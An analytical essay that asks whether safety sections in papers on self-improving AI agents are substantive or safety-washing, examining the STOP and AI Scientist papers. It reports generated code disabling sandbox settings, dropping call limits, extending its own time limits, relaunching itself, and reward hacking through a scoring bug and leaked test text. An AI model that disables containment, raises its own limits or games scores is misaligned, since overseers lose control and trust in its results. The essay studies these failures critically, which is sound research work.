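# Safety Sections in Self-Improving Agent Papers: Substance or Safety-Washing?

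## What safety sections are and how they can be judged

A self-improving agent is an AI agent that changes its own code, prompts or tools and keeps the changes that score better on a test. Research groups have published a series of such systems since 2023, and their papers often include a passage on the risks of the work. The term "safety section" covers any such passage, including an ethics statement, a paragraph under "limitations", an account of a test in a sealed computing environment, or several pages headed "Safety Discussion". Some readers see these sections as a good habit becoming common, while others see them as reassuring language around research whose purpose is to make AI more capable.

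### How a self-improving agent works

A self-improving agent is built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, including working code. The model only returns text, so an ordinary program around it, called the scaffold, sends it prompts, gives it tools such as the ability to edit files and run commands, and combines its answers. Researchers then add a test, usually a fixed set of tasks with a score. The agent proposes a change to its own scaffold, the new version takes the test, and if the score goes up, the new version becomes the starting point for the next change. The model itself stays the same.

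The loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) is a compact example. It starts from a "seed improver", a program that takes some code and a way of scoring it and uses a language model to produce better code. The improver then receives its own code as the thing to improve:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here L is the language model, I_t is the improver after t rounds, and û scores an improver by how much it helps on other tasks. The choice of û reflects the intuition that a program good at improving other programs will probably be good at improving itself. If so, each gain makes the next easier to find, which is what "recursive self-improvement" means. Otherwise, the agent tunes itself to a test and then stalls. Evidence that an agent improves itself therefore doesn't show that the improvement is recursive in any strong sense.

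The design of self-improving agents creates two hazards. The first is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. The score mainly determines which new versions of the agent are kept, so every later version can descend from one that games the test. The second hazard is that the agent writes and runs code that no person has read. Researchers usually run this code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside.

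### Why researchers discussed the risk before 2023

Worry about self-improving machines is much older than the systems themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but that it would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

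A year later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described something closer to the modern loop, in words that reappear in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once that changed, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process", and he left open whether people could keep control of it. Language models give present-day agents some of that understanding, but researchers substitute a test score for the ability to recognise improvements, and the score can rise without a real improvement.

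Neither man had a working system to study, but Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) had several small ones when they wrote *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They called the general method open-ended search, a process that keeps producing new things, as biological evolution does, whereas ordinary machine learning pushes towards one fixed objective. All three did this work at Uber AI. Jeff Clune later co-wrote the papers on The AI Scientist (2024) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), so the essay also records what he thought the problem was before he helped build those systems.

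Ecoffet and colleagues separate three things that can differ. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentive is the pressure the algorithm actually applies. Agent incentives are the goals the resulting agents pursue. As an illustration, they suppose that evolution had aimed at a beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only survival and reproduction, and the humans it produced follow neither the aim nor the incentive exactly. They feel hunger and desire, and they invented birth control. For a self-improving agent, the ideal objective might be a useful and safe programming assistant, while the explicit incentive is a benchmark score. Reward hacking arises from the gap between the two. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects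 the same dirt forever.

On their account, open-ended search is harder to control because the experimenter only sets the conditions and waits, more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product. They imagine one society that funds all basic research and shares every finding, and another where a central agency decides what scientists work on and whom they may tell. The first will invent more, including dangerous things, while the second may invent very little. They do not claim to know the right point between the two, and the evidence they collected from nature is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes within thirty generations, but an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees".

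One problem on their list, which they called selective discovery, bears directly on self-improving agents. It is the problem of finding the good points in a search space without ever trying the catastrophic ones. A self-improving agent has to run a change to score it, so a harmful change has already run by the time anyone learns that it was harmful. In 2020 they could treat this as a fairly distant concern, because they thought open-ended search in the real world was too expensive and expected it to happen in simulation. But an agent that writes software doesn't need a simulation. Its code runs on a real computer from the start, and often only the sandbox separates it from everything else.

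Ecoffet and colleagues offered "few confident recommendations", but they proposed experiments, such as splitting one search into several copies with different random seeds to see how far the results drift apart. They also wanted researchers to study control in low-stakes systems before the stakes rose. Their proposals are a useful standard for judging later safety sections because they came from inside the field.

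### What "safety-washing" means

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", whose stock example is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the environment and also lowers the laundry bill. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay written for the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk post, defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case. The tactics it lists include adopting whichever idea of safety is convenient, and featuring a safety team in publicity while giving it little power. In this public-relations sense, a company wants to look careful, and the result is little research, or research with a safety theme but not much effect on safety.

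Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. They also devised a way to detect the conditions for it. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability. Each model's capabilities score was its position along the direction in which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The general benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two safety benchmarks tracked general ability at least as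 well as a typical test of general ability does.

Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. The rest did not. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) had a weak negative correlation with capability, and models flattered users more as they improved. A low correlation rules out only one way of being misled, and the researchers point out that it does not make a benchmark good.

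Their method cannot grade an ethics statement, but its logic applies wherever authors present a higher score as a gain in safety. To avoid mistaking greater ability for greater safety, researchers sometimes hold the model constant while they compare safety methods. In a self-improving agent, the model already stays constant while the scaffold grows more able with each round, so a constant model doesn't guarantee constant ability.

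A third sense of "safety-washing" came out of arguments among safety researchers over work done inside AI companies. In this sense, money and reputation bias the research, so its mistakes tend to favor the employer even if nobody planned it. People who use the word this way compare the researchers to a tobacco company's statisticians, most of whom probably found some way to think of their work as honest. One opponent objected that plain error, including error from subtle biases people absorb from their surroundings, is a simpler explanation than intentional safety-washing, and that the charge amounts to a personal attack on researchers who sincerely care about safety. The two sides also disagree about whether safety-washing can be accidental. One participant said that "accidental" safety-washing was close to a contradiction, like accidental first-degree murder, and another answered that most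 greenwashing involves no conscious scheming either. Ren and colleagues side with the broader usage, writing that people can exploit the ambiguity "intentionally or not". One cause they name is that people assume by default that work by well-known safety researchers is safety work.

Each sense needs its own kind of proof.

| Sense | What would support the charge | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
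| Public relations with little safety behind it | Publicity that outruns the work; for a charge of deceit, drafts, messages or testimony showing that the authors knew | Safety work that cost the authors time, money or performance |
| A capability gain under a safety label | A safety measure that rises with general ability across systems | A safety gain that remains when ability stays constant |
| Incentives that skew the work without intent | Errors across many papers that mostly favour the authors or their employer | Errors in both directions, or unflattering results that the authors volunteered |

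A charge about intent is the hardest to establish from outside, because a published paper rarely shows what its authors knew and left out. A charge about effect is easier to establish, because a safety section that leads a careful reader to believe something the experiments contradict is misleading whatever its authors meant. The third charge falls in between, and no single paper can settle it. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make the work look better or worse, the probability that five mistakes would all make it look better is 1 in 32. Such a pattern is suggestive at best, especially since critics look for mistakes of that kind.

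Sometimes there is also no agreed standard for judging a safety claim, as there is for a hotel's water use, which can be metered. In a comment on *beware safety washing*, the forum's own copy of the essay, one reader defended a researcher whose team works on near- and medium-term dangers from existing systems. That researcher is making AI safer in the ordinary sense, but could still be accused of safety-washing by someone who thinks only human extinction counts. Few critics of self-improving agents have accused a particular paper of safety-washing. Most of their charges are narrower, and calling them "safety-washing" would add a claim about motive that the critics did not make.

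### Five questions for a safety section

Narrower charges need more specific tests. A reader can ask five questions about any safety section without first deciding what its authors intended.

1. Does the passage measure anything? A sentence stating that all code ran in a sandbox describes a precaution. A count of how often the agent tried to get round the sandbox, over a known number of runs, is a measurement, and another group can repeat it. Small counts need care. If an agent misbehaves in none of n independent runs, the true rate could still be about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a clean record over 100 runs is compatible with three incidents in every hundred. A number can also track the wrong quantity. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common gauge of whether a model's confidence is well founded, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy across chat models.

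2. Does it report unwelcome results? Authors who disclose that their agent cheated on its test hand their critics a weapon, which is a reason to believe them. It is a weaker reason than it looks, because an agent clever enough to cheat also makes impressive publicity. The detail helps here: how often it happened, how the authors noticed, and whether they went looking for more cases.

3. Do its claims match the rest of the paper? This needs only the paper, its appendices and any code the authors released. If the safety section mentions human oversight, the description of the method should show who reviewed what, and at which point in the loop.

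4. Did it change what was done? A limit that researchers set before an experiment shapes the experiment, and a paragraph they add afterwards leaves it as it was. When one group of safety researchers proposed a standard risk questionnaire for papers, a critic compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students rush through just before a deadline, having already settled on the study they want. A defender replied that a written answer at least commits the authors to a specific claim that others can attack. Both could be right. A safety section might do nothing for its own experiment and still help the next reader.

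5. Could anyone outside have required a change? External review means a check by people outside the project who can require a change or stop the work. Comment after release does not qualify, however sharp it is. *Beware safety-washing* recommends outside validation, on the model of food labels such as Certified Humane, and warns that people can game standards too. A "no" to this question implies nothing about the authors' sincerity, since they may have had no such body to turn to.

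### The two positions

The case for these safety sections starts with the alternatives. A paper on self-improving agents could leave out the dangers entirely, and a company could build the same system and publish nothing. The researchers who wrote safety sections worked in the open, mostly with language models that other people could already use, at a scale where a failure would do little harm. That is close to what Ecoffet and colleagues had asked for. When an agent misbehaved, the field gained a documented case it would otherwise lack. When a safety claim was too strong, outsiders could find the error because the claim was published alongside the experiments. Every science adopts such habits unevenly at first, and if critics punish the first imperfect attempts, later researchers will write less.

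The case against safety sections is that the people who gained from the result chose which risks to mention, which tests to run and when the tests were good enough. A sandbox protects the machine that runs one experiment, but it does not stop anyone from repeating the published method with a stronger model and fewer precautions. The reassurance also does harm, including two effects that *Beware safety-washing* describes for companies in general: a false sense of security, and a weaker incentive to reduce the risk, since the authors already have credit for caring about it. This can happen without bad faith, because sincere researchers can write a candid safety section and still run exactly the experiment they would have run without one. On this view, these papers should be compared with work that someone outside had the power to stop, and by that standard a well-written paragraph counts for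 very little.

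## 2023: the Self-Taught Optimizer paper and its sandbox test

By the autumn of 2023, safety researchers were already listing AI systems that improve AI systems. Woodside (2023), in *Examples of AI Improving AI*, included GPU circuits designed by AI and models trained on AI feedback instead of human feedback. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, last updated that list on 2 October. A day later, Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Tauman Kalai posted *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, in which a program calls OpenAI's GPT-4 to rewrite itself. Zelikman and Kalai did the work at Microsoft Research. The four also tried to measure one of the dangers by counting how often GPT-4 wrote code that would leave its sandbox, and they published their argument that the work was worth doing, so readers can check both.

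### How the loop runs

The seed improver is a short Python program. It takes a piece of code to improve, a function for scoring it, and access to a language model. It prompts the model to act as an expert programmer and make an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial", and includes the current code and the text of the scoring function in the prompt. GPT-4 returns several candidates, and the seed improver scores them and keeps the best.

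So far this is ordinary automated programming. To turn the improver on itself, the researchers needed a score for improvers, and they built one out of other tasks. Each task is a pair (u, s), where u is the task's scoring function and s is a starting solution. Given the pair and the language model L, an improver I returns a new solution, I(u, s, L). Its "meta-utility" is the average score of those solutions over a set D of tasks:

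û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over every (u, s) in D

The improver rewrites its own code to raise a score called û, which measures how well it turns weak starting solutions into good ones. GPT-4 learns only that û is an average over some tasks from the description it sees. It never sees the tasks during self-improvement, so it can't write an improver with the answers built in.

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labelled by whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong. A program must work out the rule from 100 labelled strings and then label 20 new ones. Random guessing gets about half right. With GPT-4, the seed improver produced solutions that averaged about 61%. Across five runs, the mean score on fresh puzzles rose over the rounds of self-improvement,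 though scores in individual runs sometimes fell.

The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five tasks not used to develop it. It beat the seed improver on all five, but the margins varied widely. On 3-SAT, where a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, it rose from 20.6% to 22.1%.

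Weaker models mostly failed. Only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained at least 3%, and the average got worse with each round. Results also declined with Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes that did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the improver's longer code.

### "Recursively self-improving", but not fully

The paper's full title contains the words "Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation". In the abstract, the researchers write that because the language models do not change, "this is not full recursive self-improvement". The title and the caveat are compatible, since a program was applied to itself while GPT-4 stayed the same. But neither shows whether each gain made the next one easier, because the caveat is only about whether the model's weights change.

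The experiments don't show whether an improver gets better at improving itself. They score improvers on parity puzzles and similar tasks, and the researchers note that an improver can get better at those without getting better at self-improvement. They add that it is hard even to define skill at improving improvers without circularity. An appendix proposes a definition that avoids this problem. It starts with a program M that searches for high-scoring code and a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, M is scored on the ordinary tasks. On tails, M produces a new version of itself, and the coin is flipped again for that version. The average result is a well-defined score. The process uses about 1/λ generations on average, so λ = 0.1 rewards programs that are still getting better after ten. This score is close to what the word "recursive" implies, but the researchers used û as a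 stand-in for it in their experiments.

The limited evidence points towards a slowdown. The researchers observed that the changes became less creative over successive rounds, and that later ones tended to refine an existing idea, for instance by storing results to avoid repeating work. But they also report that one improver acquired its central search strategy only at the seventh step.

A summary of *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* on the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy credits it with "the first concrete demonstration of recursive self-improvement" in code generation by language models, without mentioning the caveat that this is not full recursive self-improvement. The researchers can't control how others summarise their work, but they did choose a title that calls the code generation "recursively self-improving".

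### The rules that the loop selected against

Before the sandbox test, the researchers had a smaller problem with their limits on how often a generated program could call the language model and the scoring function. When they did not strictly enforce the limits, most early programs still respected them, but the programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver kept those. GPT-4 also tended to drop the limits when it rewrote the improver, giving "simplification" as the reason, and in at least one proposal it tried to get a higher limit.

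This is the most instructive safety finding in the paper, although the paper gives no count. If a few programs break a rule and breaking it raises the score, the loop will find them and build on them, even if GPT-4 has no desire for more computing time. In response, the researchers moved the limits out of the seed improver's prompt, where later versions could delete them, and into the description of the scoring function. They acknowledge that the limits are now further from the code and the model may take less notice of them.

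### The sandbox test

The researchers then changed the seed improver to make clear that generated code should run in a sandbox. They had GPT-4 produce 10,000 independent improvements of that program, and a small fraction contained code that would have run outside the sandbox. They repeated the test with GPT-3.5, and then with both models after adding a comment to the code that warned against changing the sandbox setting.

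| Model | Flagged without warning, of 10,000 | Flagged with warning, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 (0.42%; 95% interval 0.31–0.57%) | 46 (0.46%; 0.35–0.61%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 (0.12%; 0.07–0.21%) | 17 (0.17%; 0.11–0.27%) |

The rates went up with the warning, which the researchers report along with the fact that the rise is not statistically significant for either model. The standard check divides the difference between two rates by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

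z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is the rate in both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples. For GPT-4 with and without the warning, the difference is 0.0004 and the denominator is about 0.00094, so z is about 0.4. For GPT-3.5, z is about 0.9. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if z is at least 1.96. Comparing GPT-4's rate of 0.42% with GPT-3.5's 0.12% gives z of about 4.1, which would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. The researchers describe the behaviour as more than twice as common in GPT-4. The ratio is 3.5, with a plausible range from about 1.8 to 6.6.

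A result that falls short of significance can mean that the warning did nothing or that the test was too small to detect an effect. With 10,000 samples on each side, the test had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a warning that halved GPT-4's rate to 0.21%. If the warning had cut the rate by a quarter, the chance would have been about 23%, and raising it to 80% would have taken some 52,000 samples on each side. The observed rate rose with the warning, and the counts are compatible with anything from a cut of about 28% to a rise of about 66%. The test is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit from the warning, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

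This arithmetic covers only the random variation between samples from one prompt. All 10,000 programs answer the same request, with the same warning comment in the same place. Another wording might do much better or worse, and more samples from this prompt would not show that. In a real run, the improver also rewrites the prompt from round to round.

The researchers' caption describes 0.42% as small but non-zero, which is fair for a single program, but the loop generates many. The sandbox version allowed 25 calls to the scoring function per round. If a round scored 25 candidates, each with an independent 0.42% chance of containing such code, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9958²⁵, or about 10%. Over four rounds it would be about 34%. Such a candidate would still have to win on score to survive, but the episode with the limits shows that rule-breaking code sometimes wins.

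### What the text check could see

The researchers searched each of the 40,000 programs for two short pieces of text that normally indicate code running outside the sandbox, and counted the program if it contained either. They did not run any of the programs.

Such a check can undercount, because a program that left the sandbox in some other way would pass. It can also overcount, because one of the two pieces of text is an ordinary Python command with legitimate uses, and because a program may contain a line that never executes. The researchers acknowledge this second problem, but reply that including such code at all goes against good safety practice. That is a reasonable standard for a code reviewer, but it makes the figure a measure of careless code rather than of programs leaving the sandbox.

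The researchers could have checked the overcounting fairly easily by reading the 42 flagged programs from GPT-4 and reporting how many would really have run outside the sandbox. They did inspect the model's written plans by hand and found nothing that looked malicious. Every comment on removing the sandbox gave efficiency or a similar reason, though they add that a model's "intent" is ill-defined. Undercounting would be much harder to rule out. If a reader went through 1,000 unflagged programs and found no missed cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be 0.3%, nearly as large as the measured rate.

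The comparison between models has the same problems. GPT-4 wrote more complex solutions, while the researchers found GPT-3.5's implementations "overly simplistic". Longer and more ambitious code has more places for the tell-tale text to appear. The 3.5-fold gap is therefore a real difference in the text the two models produced, but it is weak evidence that more capable models are more inclined to escape. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

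The abstract also doesn't match the appendix. In the abstract, the researchers say they measure how often the generated code "bypasses a sandbox", but in the appendix they explain that they ran no code for this experiment, so none of it bypassed a sandbox. The error, if it is one, makes GPT-4 look more dangerous than the evidence shows, which would not reassure readers. It also makes the experiment sound like a test of containment, when the researchers tested whether a model leaves a setting alone.

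For the experiments that did run generated code, the researchers describe a minimal function that helped with debugging and blocked some unwanted libraries. The sandbox they studied was thus separate from the precautions they relied on, and the 0.42% is not evidence of how safe the main experiments were. The practical danger was probably slight, since GPT-4 was writing puzzle solvers. But a reader who saw "sandbox" in the abstract could easily assume it referred to the safeguard in use.

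### An accuracy above 1000%

The paper's clearest case of reward hacking came from an oversight in the researchers' scoring code. They initially scored the parity puzzle by dividing the number of predictions that matched the true labels by the number of test strings. They had not considered that generated code might return its predictions in an array of a different shape. When that happened, the calculation produced an "accuracy" of over 1000% instead of failing.

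An array shape mismatch could explain the 1000% score. With 20 test strings, the mismatch can make NumPy compare every prediction with every label, which gives 400 comparisons instead of 20. About half match by chance, and 200 matches divided by 20 strings is 10, or 1000%. If this is what happened, a program that guessed at random would have scored about as well as a perfect one, and both would have scored at least ten times as high as any program without the mismatch.

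The researchers call this reward hacking because a badly specified score led the loop to select a behaviour that nobody intended. The label fits that definition whether or not GPT-4 noticed the flaw. The paper's theoretical appendix assumes a score that never exceeds 1, but the first version of the actual score did. The version they print in the appendix forces both arrays into the same shape before comparing them.

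The researchers disclosed the failure themselves, which counts in their favour. But it was easy to spot because an accuracy above 100% is impossible. If the flaw had raised the score from 61% to 80%, it would have looked like a success. The researchers don't report how often the problem occurred or whether they searched for subtler examples, and they leave techniques for preventing reward hacking to future work.

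### The researchers' case for going ahead

Under the heading "Concerns about Developing STOP", the researchers quote Minsky's 1966 warning and then defend the project. In a short impact statement, they write that the research contributes to the study of a problem in a way "that is net beneficial". They do not estimate the benefits or the harms, so this claim depends entirely on their arguments.

The researchers begin with the point from the abstract that STOP leaves the language model unchanged, so it is not full recursive self-improvement. This limits what the system can become, because an improved scaffold still relies on the same GPT-4. But a few lines later they note that companies were starting to let customers fine-tune closed models (adjust their weights with extra training) and that someone could plausibly add this to the loop. The limit therefore applies to their experiment and would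 not bind anyone who extended the method. In the conclusions, they use the same fact differently, as an indication that a self-optimising language model does not need to alter its weights. If that is right, the unchanged weights are less reassuring.

On misuse, the researchers do not believe that STOP's scaffolds are better than those that experts build by hand, and they reason that if so, STOP does not currently enable additional misuse. They hedge this belief but don't test it. Their experiments compare STOP with the seed improver, a single attempt at improvement, and a simple loop that keeps the best result and tries again, which averaged 64.2% on the parity puzzle. They don't include published expert designs such as Tree-of-Thoughts, which has a model explore several branches of reasoning. Elsewhere the researchers stress how inventive GPT-4 was. It proposed a search strategy resembling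 Tree-of-Thoughts, although its training data ended before that method existed, and simulated annealing, a classic optimisation technique that to their knowledge nobody had applied as a scaffold. This doesn't contradict their belief about expert scaffolds, because an idea is not a working system. But even if that belief is right, the inference about misuse has a gap. Most people who might misuse an AI system are not experts at building scaffolds, and a tool that matched an expert's work would help them a good deal.

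The third argument comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. According to the researchers, he argued in a July 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum that progress in scaffolds and agents has an advantage over progress in language models because people can interpret it. A scaffold is a program in readable code, while a model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read well. The researchers make the same point in their impact statement and add that readable code makes unintended behaviour easier to detect.

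STOP partly supports this. The improvers it produced are a few dozen lines long, and the researchers could explain what several of them do and identify the step at which one strategy appeared. But with 10,000 programs per condition, the researchers searched for two pieces of text instead of reading every program. They noticed the scoring flaw because it produced an impossible number. The scaffold is also only half of the system. GPT-4 still writes the candidate programs, and the scaffold does not show why it writes the ones it does.

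The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that progress in scaffolds replaces progress in models. If it does, capability gains come in a form that people can inspect, which is a real benefit. If companies keep training stronger models at the same pace, better scaffolds add to those gains and make each new model more capable from the day it arrives. The experiments provide no evidence about which of these is true, and supporters and critics of STOP would probably disagree mainly on this point.

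Finally, the researchers would rather see problems first with GPT-4 in simplified settings than with more powerful models in real use. This is the best supported of their four arguments. Ecoffet and colleagues had asked for the same thing in 2020, and STOP documented two failures, reporting a rate for one of them, on dated versions of models that outsiders could also query. The researchers also released their code. The conclusions add that people may misjudge what a model can do if nobody tests strong scaffolds.

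The example is weaker than the principle it supports. The researchers write that the simplistic ways current models disable the sandbox are "easily detectable", but their detector looked only for simplistic ways and would have missed subtler attempts. GPT-4 was also a strong model in 2023, and the researchers call it one when they explain why STOP worked with it and not with GPT-3.5. It was weak only compared with models that did not exist yet, and the same could be said of any model at its release.

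None of the four arguments could have led the researchers to do anything differently, because this general case for the project sets no condition under which they would have held back a result or the code. By contrast, the trouble with the limits on model calls led them to redesign a prompt, and the scoring flaw led them to fix a function.

### Later wording and first readers

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* has three public versions, dated from October 2023 to August 2024. The abstract for a 2023 NeurIPS workshop and the 2024 text include the same caveat about full recursive self-improvement and the same clause about how often the code bypasses a sandbox. In the workshop abstract, the researchers "critically consider concerns" about self-improving technology and refer to "proof-of-concept experiments". The 2024 text drops "critically" and "proof-of-concept". These are probably an editor's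 trims, but they make the result sound slightly firmer and the scrutiny slightly lighter.

The impact statement also moved. In an earlier 2024 version, it came straight after the conclusions in the body of the paper and cited Section 8, then the discussion of concerns, for the reasons the work is worthwhile. By August 2024 it was the last appendix and still cited Section 8, which had become the conclusions. The outdated reference is a trivial mistake, but it suggests that nobody reread the safety argument closely before the final version went out.

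Little outside comment can be traced to that autumn, and none of it is critical. The newsletter Turing Post mentioned the paper in passing as a possible basis for "self-reproducing automata", and the podcast AGI Breakdown (2023) noted the sandbox analysis without disputing it.

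## 2024: The AI Scientist and the dispute over what its incidents showed

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* drew almost no public argument about safety, but the next well-known case drew one within days. In August 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released a system that produced machine-learning papers from start to finish, built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described how the system worked and listed several unexpected things it had done. The company's announcement went further and described the system "modifying and launching its own execution script". Many readers concluded that an AI system had rewritten itself to get around a limit. The evidence suggests a more mundane explanation, although the researchers had also left out precautions that they recommended to everyone else.

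### How the system wrote a paper

The AI Scientist starts from a template that a person supplies, containing plotting code, a blank paper in conference format and a small working program that trains a model. A language model proposes research ideas, scores them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to discard any ideas too close to existing work. Then Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model, edits the template's experiment code, and an outer program runs it. If the code fails or takes too long, the outer program returns the error to Aider, which has up to four more attempts to fix it. Aider takes notes on the results and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds, then writes the paper section by section.

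Another language model reviews the finished paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. On 500 older submissions to a different conference, its accept-or-reject decisions had a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. Generating a paper cost less than $15.

The AI Scientist edits an experiment, while its own scaffold (the prompts, the outer program and the reviewer) stays the same from one paper to the next. It can use past ideas and their review scores when it proposes new ones, but it doesn't keep better versions of itself, so it isn't a self-improving agent in the sense used so far. It belongs in this history partly because it did research on machine learning. Sakana AI wrote that it hoped to use the process to produce "self-improving AI research in a closed-loop system", and ended its announcement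 by inviting applications from people who wanted to make the AI that improves AI. The system also belongs here because the phrase about the execution script led people to discuss it as if it had already begun to modify itself.

### What the researchers disclosed

Lu and colleagues admit under the heading "Safe Code Execution" that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code", and they describe the resulting problems. In one run the system wrote a command into the experiment file that started the experiment again, and Python processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another it saved a copy of the model in training after every update step, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments. It also occasionally imported Python libraries that the researchers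 did not recognise.

Ordinary software behavior can explain the runaway processes and the full disk, without any ambition on the system's part. The command involved, Python's `os.system`, makes the calling program wait until the new one finishes. A script that ends by starting itself therefore never finishes, and every earlier copy stays in memory. A small model with ten million parameters takes up about 120 megabytes on disk when saved with the extra numbers that training needs, so eight thousand copies take up about 960 gigabytes.

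Lu and colleagues recommend strict sandboxing to anyone who runs the system, including containers (sealed environments for running software), no internet access except to the paper database, and limits on storage. They do not explain why they ran it without these measures themselves.

The paper's next paragraph describes "unexpected positive results from the lack of guardrails". The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for results in one template, and every successful run fixed the error. The system also sometimes produced plots that surprised them. A sandbox would not have prevented either result, since a program inside a container can create folders and draw plots. The researchers credited the lack of containment with benefits that came from letting the system edit code freely.

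The disclosure also lacks numbers. Lu and colleagues write "in one run", "in some cases" and "occasionally", although they report totals of 412 ideas and 184 completed papers for two of their three research areas. A reader can't use those totals to calculate an incident rate, because the passage doesn't link the incidents to the runs that produced them. The STOP researchers at least reported a rate for the behavior they worried about, even if their text check measured it badly.

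The paper's clearest case of reward hacking appears outside this passage. In the language-modelling experiments, a few of the system's ideas improved the model's score by letting it see text that it was supposed to predict. In a general description of the research area, Lu and colleagues write that these ideas "effectively cheat" and present them as one way of getting impressive but deceptive results. This is arguably more serious for automated research than a full disk, which is easy to notice, because a false result can end up in a paper. Their advice on the problem, which is to check implementations by hand before trusting any reported result, appears in a list of common failures.

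### "Bloopers", and how the story spread

Sakana AI's announcement presented two of the incidents under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers". The company wrote that the system "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success", and illustrated this with screenshots of the relaunch and the time limit. It added that sandboxing could mitigate such issues and that the full report discussed them in depth. That discussion is two paragraphs long, and one of them is about the benefits of having no guardrails. The announcement left out the terabyte of storage, the need for someone to intervene, and the report's admission that sandboxing was minimal.

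The paper and the announcement also differ on which file the system changed. Lu and colleagues wrote that the relaunch command was "in the experiment file", which the system was supposed to edit. The announcement's phrase "its own execution script" suggests the program that runs The AI Scientist. A reader of the announcement could not tell that these were different files.

Journalists repeated the stronger version. *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, an excerpt on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the news site Ars Technica as reporting that the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code". A later text of the same Ars Technica article, *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (Edwards, 2024), describes the system as "attempting to modify its own experiment code". The added words "attempting" and "experiment" are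 a substantial correction, because they describe an attempted change to the file where the system was supposed to work.

The researchers did warn users in the README, the introductory notes that accompany the code, which is preserved in a copy of the *AI Scientist* project. They cautioned that the software runs code written by a language model, which might use dangerous packages, reach the web or start new processes, and they asked users to run it in a container. The warning was clear and placed where users would look, but it left containment up to them.

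### Mowshowitz's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, responded in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), which appeared on 15 August on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk post. He noted with delight that "sakana" sounds like the Hebrew word for danger. (In Japanese it means fish.)

His main complaint was that the researchers had noticed a warning and enjoyed it. He remarked that the section on safe code execution read as if the researchers opposed it, and that after noticing "this tiny implication" they seemed to think the episode was mostly good. He said that anyone whose AI writes and runs code on its own should sandbox it "at a bare minimum".

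He also interpreted the incidents as the system seeking more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself in order to write a science paper. He linked this to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and freedom from interference, because those help with almost any goal. If the system had really begun to do this, it would be a small real example of behavior safety researchers had predicted from theory.

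Mowshowitz called this system a "harmless toy example", which he said was the best kind, and was glad to have it. He worried about how people would respond to later, less harmless examples. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has long written about existential risk, who compared the situation with computer security, which engineers found very hard to add after building computers for capability first. Sandberg thought it reasonable to push for performance while the risk was low, but feared that researchers would get used to working that way. He also said the incidents resembled the behavior of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the late 1970s.

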